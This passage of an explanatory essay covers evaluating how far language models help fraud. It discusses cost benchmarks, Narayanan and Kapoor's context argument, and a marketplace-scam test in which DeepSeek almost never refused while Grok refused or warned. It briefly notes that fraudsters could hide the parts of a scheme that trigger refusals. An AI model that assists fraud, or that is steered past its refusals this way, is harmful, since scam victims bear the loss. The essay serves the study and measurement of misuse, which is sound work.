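Developers can also run these tests before release, when they can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Testing early matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't ban a fraudster's account afterwards. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks partly for a similar reason. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI, but those are expensive and can test only existing systems. Benchmarks let them estimate the effect of more capable models before those models exist.

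A test can reasonably leave out the other inputs when fraudsters can easily buy them at a steady price. Those inputs then cost the same whichever model the fraudster uses, so testing the models alone correctly shows whether the total cost rises or falls, but it overstates the percentage change. Suppose a new model cuts the cost of a conversation from ten cents to two, and each conversation also uses up an eight-cent account. The model's cost falls by 80%, but the total falls from 18 cents to 10, or by 44%. An evaluator who knows the price of an account can easily correct for this.

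Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether a model's output is harmful depends on context the model often doesn't have. A phishing email can read exactly like an honest work email, because the harm is in the attachment or the linked page. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless for ordinary work. Defences against misuse therefore have to be mainly outside the model, in places such as email filters.

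The dating apps that ran on Claude support this argument, since their instructions looked like an ordinary companion chatbot's. But models respond differently when the context is visible. In Squire's marketplace scam, Grok refused or warned the buyer every time, while DeepSeek almost never did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a fraudster would choose DeepSeek, or hide the parts of the scheme that triggered Grok's refusals and warnings.

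Their argument is also stronger against tests of refusal than tests of capability. A model may be unable to tell whether it is working for a fraudster, but evaluators can still measure how many minutes of work it saves and what it costs to run. Banks and email providers can use those figures to estimate how many more attempts to prepare for, even if all the defences are outside the model.

Developers could run the cheap tests on every model. They would need the expensive ones, a trial with people or a full mock fraud, only when a new model saves much more labour than the last one, gets more money from the same simulated victim, or produces something fraudsters previously had to buy.
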